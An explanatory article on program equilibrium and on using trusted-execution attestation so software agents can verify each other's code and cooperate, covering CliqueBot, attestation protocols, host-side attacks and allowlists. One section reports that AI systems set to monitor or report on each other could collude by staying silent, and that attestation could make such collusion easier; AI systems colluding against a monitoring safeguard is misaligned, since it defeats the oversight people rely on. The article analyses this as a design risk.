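# Trusted execution environments as a practical route to program equilibrium between agents

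## What are program equilibrium and remote attestation?

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It concerns games in which each player submits a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the others' code before it moves. In such games, self-interested players can sustain cooperation that would otherwise fail. Remote attestation is a computer security procedure in which a processor proves to someone elsewhere which program it has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a group of processor features that isolate a running program from the machine's owner. Game theorists assumed that programs could read one another's code, and attestation might make that assumption true for software agents whose owners have no reason to trust each other.

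### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation are usually credited with the game, and Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) presents a version in which two programmers each have private disk space and must decide whether to open it to public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open.

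Suppose the two choose once, at the same moment, and never deal with each other again. Call opening up "cooperate" and refusing "defect", and put numbers on the four outcomes, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard labels for these payoffs are T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker, 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma.

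Row does better by defecting, whatever Column does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

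Talking beforehand doesn't fix this. Row can promise to cooperate if Column will, but once Column has cooperated, Row scores 2 points more by breaking the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to theories of "transparent" players, whose intentions are visible to everyone. It is unclear why a player would act on a visible intention when dropping it would earn more points. The entry treats conditional strategies as more convincing when they are algorithms, because a player can't reconsider once the algorithm is fixed.

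### Games played by programs

A program game puts that remedy into the rules. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's program as input and outputs a move. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a compact definition. Start from an ordinary two-player game with payoff functions u₁ and u₂, and fix a set Σ of permitted programs. Write run(p, q) for the move that program p makes after reading program q. If Row submits p and Column submits q, their payoffs are

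U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p, q), run(q, p))

U₂(p, q) = u₂(run(p, q), run(q, p))

A pair of programs (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every p in Σ, and

U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every q in Σ.

In words, neither player gains by switching to another program. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions.

The definition requires every program to halt, whatever input it reads. If two programs each run the other to find out its move, they could run forever, and neither player would have a payoff. Tennenholtz avoided this by allowing only a small programming language without loops. He also assigned a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a program with faulty syntax, so that nobody gains by doing so.

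The simplest cooperative program in this setting now goes by the name CliqueBot:

```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

CliqueBot compares the two players' programs character by character. When both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Column submits any other text, Row's CliqueBot defects. Column then gets 1 if its program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so a player who deviates loses at least 2.

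Here are the payoffs when the players may choose among CliqueBot and the two programs that ignore their input:

| | CliqueBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The lower right four cells are the old Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary game, Column's choice has no effect on Row's move, so Column always does better by defecting. In the program game, changing Column's program can also change what Row's program does. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the old equilibrium still exists alongside the new one. If both players submit "always defect", neither can do better by switching alone.

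In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe CliqueBot as extremely fragile. If two groups independently write versions that differ by even one space, those versions defect against each other. Other researchers have designed programs that prove facts about their opponent or simulate it, rather than comparing text as CliqueBot does.

The phrase `my_program` also raises a small puzzle, because a program that stored a complete copy of its own text would have to be longer than itself. Tennenholtz's language avoids this by giving each program access to both programs' texts. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Nakayama considers programs that receive only a code number for their opponent and nothing about themselves. The second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that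 self-recognising programs exist even in this setting.

Self-recognising programs are older than the term "program equilibrium". Cooper and colleagues trace the idea to work by McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. Howard wrote out such a program, once in English and once in a programming language, and Rubinstein described them in words.

### Which outcomes programs can sustain

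Mutual cooperation in one famous game is a narrow result. Tennenholtz proved a much broader one, for any game with finitely many players and moves, and it turns on each player's minimax value. This is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold somebody who knows their strategies and replies as well as possible. For two players it is

v₁ = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ may be mixed strategies, which choose moves at random with fixed probabilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose Column cooperates with probability q. Row's best reply is to defect, which brings 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Column makes that as small as possible by setting q to zero, so Row's minimax value is 1. Column's is the same.

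Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs attainable in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible, meaning some combination of the players' strategies produces them, and individually rational, meaning every player gets at least their minimax value. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after older results about repeated games. In repeated games, the threat of punishment in later rounds deters players from deviating, whereas program equilibrium allows the same range of outcomes in a game played once.

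The proof extends CliqueBot. Every player submits the same program, which contains each player's part in the target outcome and the strategies that hold each player to their minimax value. Each copy looks up which player it belongs to and compares the submitted texts. If all the texts match, the copies play their parts. If one player's text differs, the other copies play the strategies that hold that player to their minimax value. The target outcome gives every player at least their minimax value, so no player can gain by deviating.

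A program equilibrium can give the players unequal payoffs. If Row always cooperates and Column cooperates on a coin flip, Row averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. This is still a program equilibrium, because Row would get only 1 after deviating. An even split at 3 each is also a program equilibrium, as are infinitely many points in between. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't determine which one the players choose, so they need another way to settle on the same program text.

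Payoffs are "feasible" here if the players can reach them by randomising independently, without a shared coin. This restriction makes no difference for the payoffs used above, because independent randomising reaches every average that a shared coin could produce. In other games, a shared coin can reach more payoffs.

The threats in these programs are credible because a submitted program carries them out as written, whereas a person might relent, since holding someone to their minimax value can also hurt the punisher. This credibility depends on the program that runs being the one the other side read. In Tennenholtz's setting, one computer receives all the programs, gives each one the text of the others, and runs them faithfully. Two companies with agents on their own servers have no such computer, so either could send over a copy of CliqueBot and run something else. *Conditional Recall* (2025)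 lists this among the standing problems of program equilibrium, along with code that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

### Enclaves, measurements and quotes

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) address the problem of the swapped program. An enclave is an isolated program instance inside a TEE. The term here also covers confidential virtual machines, in which the hardware isolates an entire operating system and its applications. On an ordinary computer, the host (the party that owns or runs the machine) can read and rewrite the memory of any running program. A TEE prevents the host from doing this to an enclave. In Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), for example, the processor reserves a region of memory that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) can access, and it encrypts data moving between the processor and the memory chips.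 The host still controls the power supply, the network connection and the enclave's inputs.

Isolation alone doesn't show a stranger what the host put inside the enclave, so the hardware also computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and initial data it loads there. A hash is a short string calculated from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and finding a second file with the same string is computationally infeasible. Comparing two measurements therefore serves the same purpose as CliqueBot's comparison of two texts. The measurement covers only what the hardware loads at the start, so two enclaves that start with the same code and data have the same measurement even if they later receive different inputs.

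The measurement needs a signature to convince anyone outside the machine. A quote is a statement, signed with a hardware-protected key, that gives an enclave's measurement and some attached data. Guttman and Ramsdell, in *Understanding Attestation*, always include a public key in that data. Only the enclave holds the matching private key, so anyone who accepts the quote can encrypt messages that only this enclave can read.

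The verifier trusts the signature because the manufacturer vouches for the signing key, either by certifying it directly or by certifying another key that does. This chain of certificates ends in a root key whose public half the manufacturer publishes. To verify a quote, the verifier follows the chain up to that root. The verifier therefore has to trust Intel, AMD or Amazon, but not the host.

Guttman and Ramsdell break that trust in SGX into three assumptions. First, a genuine processor reports only enclaves that really exist on it, and reports their code and key correctly. Second, Intel's checking service approves only signing keys that Intel issued and nobody has stolen. Third, such keys occur only on genuine processors whose own internal secret is intact. They show that if all three hold, a verified quote implies a real enclave running the measured code. They offer no evidence for the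 assumptions, and they note that a published attack had already falsified the second for the SGX of the time.

### Attestation in one direction

Remote attestation is the exchange in which an enclave presents a quote and a verifier checks it. Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, describe the sequence for SGX:

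1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the remote machine as a challenge.
2. Untrusted software on that machine passes the challenge into the enclave.
3. The enclave creates a public key and writes a short manifest that contains the key and a response to the challenge. It then asks the processor for a report that includes the enclave's measurement and a hash of the manifest.
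4. The report carries an authentication code that only enclaves on the same processor can check. A special enclave from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks it and replaces it with a signature that outsiders can verify. The report is now a quote.
5. The quote and the manifest travel back to the verifier over the host's network.
6. The verifier checks the signature and looks for any revocation of the key. It compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement it expects in an acceptable quote. Finally it confirms that the manifest matches the hash and answers the challenge.

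The nonce is a fresh random number that prevents replays. Without it, a host could run an honest program once, record the quote, shut the program down and send the recording to every later verifier.

Usually, the developer compiles the program, computes its measurement and publishes the result as a reference value, and the verifier keeps a list of these values. A verifier who has the source code and can reproduce the build exactly can calculate the value without the developer's help. But a measurement only identifies a program, so a verifier who doesn't already know which program it refers to can't learn anything about the program from it.

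To protect privacy, Intel's original scheme uses a group signature, which shows that a genuine processor produced the quote without identifying which one. The exchange gives the enclave no information about the verifier, so agents that meet as equals need proof in both directions, over a channel that ties the proofs to the conversation.

### What the main hardware families measure

Four products come up repeatedly in work on attested agents, and their measurements cover different amounts of software.

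| Family | What it isolates | What the measurement covers | Root of the certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | Code and data loaded into the enclave | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The machine's initial memory, with extra registers for software loaded during start-up | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The machine's initial contents and the layout of its memory | AMD |
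| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a rented Amazon server | The enclave's image file, with separate hashes for the operating-system kernel and the application | Amazon |

SGX reached the mass market in 2015 and isolates the least code. An enclave can be only a few thousand lines long, which makes its measurement comparatively easy to interpret. Intel's newer design, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a complete virtual machine, so existing software runs with few changes.

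AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization does the same. In its current version, SEV-SNP, a separate security processor hashes the virtual machine's contents at launch. Ménétrey and colleagues note two improvements over earlier versions. The hash now includes information about the memory pages, so a host cannot rearrange them undetected, and the virtual machine can request an attestation report at any time rather than only during launch.

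The drawback of a larger boundary is that the measurement either covers more software or covers only the software that loads first. If a virtual machine starts from a small measured loader and then fetches its application from a disk, the launch measurement identifies the loader. It identifies the application only if the loader checks the application's hash or the hardware records that hash in an additional register.

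*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that Nitro's certificate chain ends at Amazon Web Services, which also runs the machines. An agent that accepts a Nitro quote therefore trusts one company as both cloud provider and guarantor. With Intel's or AMD's chips, the guarantor and the cloud provider can be separate firms.

### Cooperation on the strength of a quote

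Put the two ideas together and the proposal is short. Each agent runs in an enclave and holds an allowlist, the set of measurements that it accepts. When it meets another agent it asks for a quote, and it follows a rule like this:

```
if quote is valid and its measurement is on my allowlist:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

An agent whose allowlist contains only its own measurement is CliqueBot, except that it compares hashes instead of program text. A longer list lets agents from different developers work together, provided someone has checked that each program on it cooperates with the agent holding the list. Duclaux and colleagues describe the general form as cooperating if and only if one can verify that the other side will. The quote is meant to provide that verification. If an owner secretly alters an agent so that it defects, the altered program has a different measurement, so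 the other agent also defects, and the owner gets 1 instead of the 3 that the original program would have earned.

How reliable the hardware must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose a cheat can get a false quote accepted with probability f, and a failed attempt brings no penalty beyond the other agent's defection. Cheating then yields 5f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 4f on average, against 3 for honest cooperation, so cooperation holds as long as f stays below one half, which is a lenient standard. In general, the limit is (R − P)/(T − P), which falls quickly as the temptation payoff T grows. If T rises from 5 to 101 and the other payoffs stay the same, cheating is worthwhile when forgeries succeed more than 2% of the time.

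## How closely does attestation match what program equilibrium assumes?

For agents in enclaves on different companies' servers, the hardware replaces only part of the shared computer that Tennenholtz assumed.

| Assumption in a program game | What an enclave supplies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Each program reads the other's source code | A signed hash of the other program | What that program does |
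| The program on show is the one that moves | A signing key that exists only inside the enclave | Moves that don't need the key |
| Every program halts and outputs a move | No guarantee, since the host controls the power | Moves that never arrive |
| The other program is the only input | Whatever inputs the host delivers | Missing or misleading inputs |
| Each player submits one program, which runs once | No limit on the number of copies | Which copy the host presents |
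| The computer is honest | A signature that leads back to the manufacturer | The manufacturer's conduct, and attacks on the chip |

### A hash in place of source code

Tennenholtz took his central idea from John von Neumann, who explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. An attestation quote supplies a hash instead of the file, and the hash is useful only for comparison with other hashes.

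Comparing hashes is enough for Tennenholtz's folk theorem, because the program in his proof only checks whether the submitted texts are identical. In principle, agents that see only hashes can therefore sustain every payoff that the theorem allows.

Copies of Tennenholtz's program may have different roles, but two enclaves with the same measurement can't have different player numbers in their measured code. Each enclave has to receive its number as an input after measurement. It should include that number in whatever it signs, or both hosts could claim the better role.

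Hashes are much less useful for the programs that researchers designed to replace CliqueBot. Cooper and colleagues, for example, study programs that run their opponents, so that they treat opponents that act the same way alike. Such a program can't run a hash. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), an agent that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate when k is large enough, and no opponent can exploit it. But the proofs are about the opponent's source code, and the results assume that each side can see the other's true operating procedures. Given only an unfamiliar hash, DUPOC would find no proof and defect.

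An agent can get the source code separately, rebuild the program, and check whether its hash matches the one in the quote. If it does, the quote links code the agent has read to a machine it can't inspect.

### Tying the program to its move

Knowing which program the other side loaded is no help if the host can ignore the program's decision and announce a different one. The remedy is for the enclave to sign its move with the private key that only it holds:

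1. The enclave puts the matching public key, or a hash of it, into the data attached to its quote. This field is small. Phala, a company whose software runs applications in TEEs, gives its size as 64 bytes and lists public keys and nonces among its common uses.
2. The other agent verifies the quote and records the public key.
3. The program decides on its move, and the enclave signs the move with the private key.
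4. The other agent accepts a move only if it carries that signature.

The host can read the signed move and refuse to pass it on, but it can't change "cooperate" to "defect" without invalidating the signature. Guttman and Ramsdell describe such messages as "entrusted to the code", on the condition that the code uses its private key only as the protocol prescribes. A program that signs anything its host gives it could complete all four steps and still offer no protection.

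Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, build the same link into a mathematical model of these processors. Whenever an enclave produces an output, the processor signs the output together with the program and an identifier for that enclave. They also point out that, because all applications rely on the same manufacturer's key, a signature made for one purpose can carry meaning in an unrelated one. A signed "cooperate" should therefore name the opponent and the session, or somebody could reuse it in another game.

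This works best when the signed message is itself the move, such as a payment from an account that only the enclave's key controls, or a signature on a contract. EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* describes a demonstration of this kind, in which agents negotiate from inside TEEs. Each agent keeps its strategy private, shares only its offers, and signs every move. EigenCloud sells the platform it describes.

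Many moves can't be carried out just by signing a message. In Tennenholtz's own example, the programmers decide whether to open their disks to the public. An enclave can sign "open", but the host owns the disk and can leave it closed. The signature might then persuade a court or an arbitrator that the host broke its word. An owner can also bypass the enclave, for example by bidding under another name after its agent has signed a promise to stay out of an auction.

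Tennenholtz assumed that the moves the programs select would take place, though he noted that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to execute those moves. An enclave may lack that authority too.

### What the host still controls

In Pass and colleagues' model, a host can "install" a program in a new enclave and "resume" an enclave, which gives it an input, runs it and returns the signed output. An enclave runs only when its host resumes it, so the host decides whether it runs, what input it receives and how many other enclaves run beside it.

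Program games allow only programs that halt. Careful programming can guarantee that a program inside an enclave halts too, but it can't stop the host from cutting the power. The real game therefore has a third result, in which the enclave returns no move, and the payoff table doesn't include it. The obvious fix is to count a missing move as defection after a deadline. Even then, a host that has already seen the other side's move can choose whether to release its own, so it matters who reveals first.

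A host that controls its enclave's inputs can exploit the simple rule of cooperating only after receiving a valid quote. Suppose Row and Column both run that rule. Row's host sends Row's quote to Column but never delivers Column's quote to Row's enclave. Column's enclave receives a valid quote and cooperates, while Row's enclave receives none and defects. Row gets 5 and Column gets 0, although both sides ran the program they had agreed on and every signature was genuine.

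*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2025) lists host-controlled input and output among the basic weaknesses of TEEs, along with the lack of any guarantee that data is fresh. Without that guarantee, a host can restart an enclave from an old saved state, though a blockchain can help prevent this.

An enclave may also need facts about the world, such as a price or an account balance. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a perfectly credible commitment can still go wrong if its inputs don't reflect the true state of the world. In the clearest case, a program has a setting that its host can switch between "cooperate" and "defect" without changing the program's measurement.

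Finally, the host can run several copies of an agent. *No Forking Way* (2023) explains that SGX cannot limit how many enclaves a malicious operating system launches from the same program. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026), Briongos, Karame and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications for vulnerability to this kind of cloning, which they say researchers have studied less than the reuse of old state. If an agent has one disk to share, its copies could each promise it to a different partner without knowing about the others.

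Copies also spoil agreements that involve chance. In the program equilibrium described earlier, Row always cooperates and Column cooperates on a coin flip, with average payoffs of 1.5 for Row and 4 for Column. If Column's host starts two copies of the agreed program, lets each flip its own coin, and presents one whose coin landed on "defect" whenever it can, Column cooperates only when both coins land on "cooperate", which happens a quarter of the time. Column's average rises to 4.5 and Row's falls to 0.75, which is less than the 1 that Row could secure by defecting.

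The enclave's key offers a defence, because two copies have the same measurement but different keys. Row can require Column to name one public key before the coin flip, and then accept a move only from the enclave with that key. Column's host can still switch that enclave off if the result is unfavourable.

### Partial knowledge of the other program

In the example with the withheld quote, Row changed its move without changing anything Column could see. A model in Duclaux and colleagues' 2026 paper shows why this is so damaging. It takes the idea of players who are partly transparent to each other and applies it to programs. Critch and colleagues cite earlier work on such players by Joseph Halpern with Rafael Pass and with Valerio Capraro.

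A program in this model doesn't receive its opponent's code. It receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map τ determines which belief each program gives rise to. If Row submits program a and Column submits program b, then

Row's move = run(a, τ₁(b))

Column's move = run(b, τ₂(a))

If the map from programs to beliefs always puts probability 1 on the true program, this is an ordinary program game. If it gives the same belief for every program, the players learn nothing from it, and the game is equivalent to the original one.

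A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit and any belief it might receive, they could switch to a program that makes whichever move they like without changing the opponent's belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player picks a program at random, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

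A single player who can change its move unseen is enough to prevent cooperation in this game. If Row can do this, it will defect. Column will then defect too, because defecting guarantees it at least 1, while cooperating would give it 0.

A host that withholds a quote hasn't switched programs, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Its reasoning still applies if a player really chooses both a program and a way of running it, and the measurement reveals only the program. The definition requires that the host be able to produce any move. It can't, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it only needs to be able to defect. If it can do so before the other side notices, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, however good the signatures are.

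Duclaux and colleagues also apply the idea to testing. If one player knows the other's program only from its answers to a set of test inputs, the other player can deviate on any input outside the set. A measurement is stronger than testing because it fixes the code for every input, but weaker because someone who hasn't seen the code learns nothing from the measurement about what the code does.

### Transparency and cooperation in experiments

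Duclaux and colleagues ran Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with eight programs to find out how much knowledge programs need in order to cooperate. Two of the programs always make the same move, four simulate their opponents, and two search for proofs about their opponents. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1.

Each program had a caution level α. It cooperated if it assigned a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure of their identity. The beliefs came from two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals made programs hard to tell apart if they acted alike against the eight programs, and syntactic signals made them hard to tell apart if their source code had a similar structure.

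The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes:

t = 1 − H(B|S) / log₂ N

Here B is the opponent's program, drawn uniformly at random from N programs, and S is the signal. H(B|S) is the average uncertainty about B, in bits, left after seeing S. The signal gives no information about the program at t = 0 and identifies it at t = 1.

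For each combination of t and α, they listed all the equilibria. They also simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. This table gives the lowest t at which an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared:

| Caution level α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
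| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as t increased. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

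Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the tendency towards cooperation came from the simulated selection. The sharp thresholds also depend on an assumption about the length of certain proofs, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold above which it appears. Duclaux and colleagues also do not prove that more transparency helps in general.

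A hash differs from the two signals they tested because it identifies some programs perfectly and reveals almost nothing about the rest. Suppose there are eight equally likely programs and an agent recognises only the hash of its own. One time in eight, it knows which program it faces; otherwise, seven candidates remain. The average uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 7/8 × log₂ 7, or about 2.46 bits, so t is only 0.18. If the agent recognised four of the eight hashes, t would be 0.67.

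In the experiments, fully cautious programs cooperated only at t = 1. Two CliqueBots that list only their own hash are just as cautious but can cooperate at t = 0.18. For them, average transparency matters much less than whether a defecting program can be mistaken for the listed one.

### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation is good for the two players but may harm other people. Sun and colleagues mention pricing algorithms that hurt consumers by colluding in online marketplaces and at petrol stations. Two sellers who both keep prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting means undercutting the other seller.

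Duclaux and colleagues designed their experiments with a similar case in mind. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to challenge another or report on it. If each system is tempted to report but both prefer that neither does, they cooperate by staying silent, and the safeguard fails. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat transparency between agents as something a designer might want to restrict. Their results suggest that giving such systems a reliable way to attest to each other would make collusion easier to sustain.

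### Trust in the manufacturer

Players in Tennenholtz's model don't have to trust whoever built the computer, but with enclaves each side relies on a manufacturer. Pass and colleagues model the simplest form of this reliance, in which a single manufacturer's key pair is behind every attestation in the world. Real products use chains of keys, and in one of Intel's schemes whoever runs the attestation service creates the key that signs quotes. In either arrangement, anyone who obtains a suitable key can sign a quote for any program without running an enclave.

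Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a secure-computing product, lists what a verifier must trust Intel to do. Intel must release only trustworthy enclaves of its own, which don't misuse the keys that certify other enclaves. It must also keep its copy of a secret root key safe and use it only as documented. A verifier can't check any of this from an attestation quote.

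Guttman and Ramsdell sort the assumptions behind attestation into three groups: how the processor behaves, how organisations create and certify keys, and how the measured code behaves. Analysing or testing the code could support the third group, but the first two require evidence about a chip and a company. The theorem about CliqueBot depends only on its code, so an agent that relies on a quote must also make assumptions about the processor and the keys.

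Sun and colleagues describe how a trusted party with its own interests could be bribed. Some learning methods require each agent to know its opponents' parameters, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves. Owners who want to keep these private could ask a mediator to vouch for them. The mediator could then take bribes to misreport, at little risk, since no single agent could prove it. A chip maker is less likely to take bribes because it has a large business to lose, but a competitor might still hesitate to rely heavily on its signature.

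Cryptographic proofs of computation can avoid this dependence. In 2023, Sun and colleagues put the time needed for such proofs at 10 to 20 times the normal running time for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model by later standards.

Even an honest manufacturer can't guarantee every quote. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence also depends on the particular TEE and on how current the verifier's reference values are. Oasis, a blockchain project that offers its own checking service, adds in *Attestation Is not Enough* that a quote describes one moment and doesn't identify the operator.

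Oasis also points out that Intel treats physical attacks as out of scope. This matters a great deal here because the host is the party with a reason to cheat and may have the machine in its own building. Researchers published physical attacks on these processors in 2025 and 2026, so the chance of a host passing off a false quote isn't zero.

### How much forgery cooperation can survive

Two rough calculations illustrate how a non-zero chance affects the incentives. Both use the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and assume a single game between players who care only about their average score.

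Let q be the probability that a cheat's false quote passes. If an attack takes no resources, the earlier calculation applies and cheating brings no gain while q is at most one half. If an attack takes resources worth c points per game, the limit rises to (R − P + c)/(T − P). The limit is three quarters when c is 1, and when c is 2 even a forgery that always works brings no gain. But someone who extracts a signing key can use it in game after game until the manufacturer revokes it, so c may become very small.

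Now take an honest agent that is deciding whether attested cooperation is worthwhile at all. Let p be the share of accepted partners whose quotes are false, and suppose that all of them defect. Cooperating with every accepted partner earns (1 − p)R + pS on average. The alternative is to run a program that always defects. Honest partners would recognise its measurement and defect too, so it would earn P. Cooperating is at least as good while

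p ≤ (R − P)/(R − S) = (3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 2/3

This assumes that the agent has to play and can't forge quotes itself.

One limit determines whether a host gains by cheating and the other whether an honest agent gains by cooperating, so a market can satisfy one and violate the other. If every host could forge quotes with a success rate above one half, every host would gain by cheating, and soon there would be no honest partners left. If instead a tenth of accepted partners belong to hosts with a stolen key that always works, and nobody else can forge anything, those hosts have a q of 1 and cheat. An honest agent still averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 by cooperating, far more than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

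Higher stakes lower the limit on p as well as on q. If an agent that cooperates with a cheat loses 97 points instead of scoring 0, then R − S is 100, and cooperation stops being worthwhile once more than 2% of accepted partners are false.

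## Which programs should an attested agent cooperate with?

An agent that has verified a quote knows the other program's measurement, but must still decide whether to cooperate. It could cooperate only with copies of itself, or with any program that behaves well enough. Looser rules let more pairs of agents cooperate, but they require more information about the other program or more trust in whoever vouches for it.

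| Acceptance rule | What the agent needs | After an update to the other program |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The measurement in the quote | Defects |
| Allowlist | The measurement and a list of accepted ones | Defects until someone adds the new measurement |
| Signer | The developer's identity in the quote | Still cooperates |
| Proof | The other program's code | Cooperates if it finds a new proof |
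| Simulation | A copy of the other program that it can run | Cooperates if the new version does |

Exact matches, allowlists and signer rules work from hashes in the quote. Proofs and simulations also need the code.

### Exact match

The strictest rule is the attested version of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose measurement matches its own. An SGX quote contains the measurement in its MRENCLAVE field, which Gramine's *Introduction to SGX* describes as the SHA-256 hash of the enclave's initial state. A program can't store this value in its own code, because adding the hash would change the hash. Instead, it has to get a report on itself from the processor and read the value there.

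An agent that cooperates only with programs identical to its own doesn't need to study them, but this rule is as fragile as CliqueBot. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a game theory researcher gives an example in an interview. One person writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The instructions mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other because their text differs. Comparing hashes can be even stricter, because identical source code may produce different measurements if the developers use different compilers.

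A partial match would accept more programs but be easy to exploit. As Oesterheld remembers it, programs in an early tournament looked for particular words in their opponents' code, and the winner contained those words but defected.

### Allowlists

An allowlist lets an agent cooperate with more programs, but someone has to check how each one acts toward that agent. A program can cooperate with one agent and defect against another. If Row's list includes even one program that defects against Row, Column's owner can switch to that program and get 5 instead of 3.

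Suppose a developer has released versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 of an agent. Version 1.2 is a security patch, and its list of programs to cooperate with leaves out 1.0, which the developer no longer considers safe. Owners of the older versions haven't updated their lists.

| Version | Its allowlist |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.2 |

With the usual payoffs, the nine possible meetings turn out like this, with the row version's payoff first:

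| | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **1.1** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **1.2** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Before the patch, every pair cooperated. Now an agent that installs it gets 0 against version 1.1, although nobody has tried to cheat. If a share s of agents run 1.2, the rest run 1.1, and they meet at random, a patched agent averages 3s and an unpatched one averages 5s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + 2s. The unpatched agent does better for every value of s, so an owner who cares only about these payoffs would never install the patch.

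Part of the problem is that version 1.2 cooperates without checking whether it is on the other agent's list. A stricter rule checks both lists:

```
if quote is valid
   and quote.measurement in my_list
   and my_measurement in their_list:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

For this to work, each enclave can send its list and put a hash of it in the data attached to its quote. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 then defect against each other and get 1 each. If a share s of agents has the patch, a patched agent averages 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s, and an unpatched one averages s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s. Installing the patch now raises an agent's average payoff only once more than half of the agents have it, so the first owners to install it still get less than they would without it.

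Owners can avoid this loss by changing the lists before the programs. They first add 1.2 to the lists used by agents running 1.1, then install 1.2, and remove 1.1 only when nobody runs it. But everyone must keep trusting the flawed version until the change is complete, which may be unacceptable if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

The hardware needs patches too. Intel says that some SGX updates come through platform software and others through processor firmware, and that attestation can show whether a platform is fully patched. These updates don't change the agent's measurement, so nobody has to edit an allowlist. But an agent that requires a fully patched platform will defect against a partner that hasn't yet installed the latest update.

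### Who maintains the list

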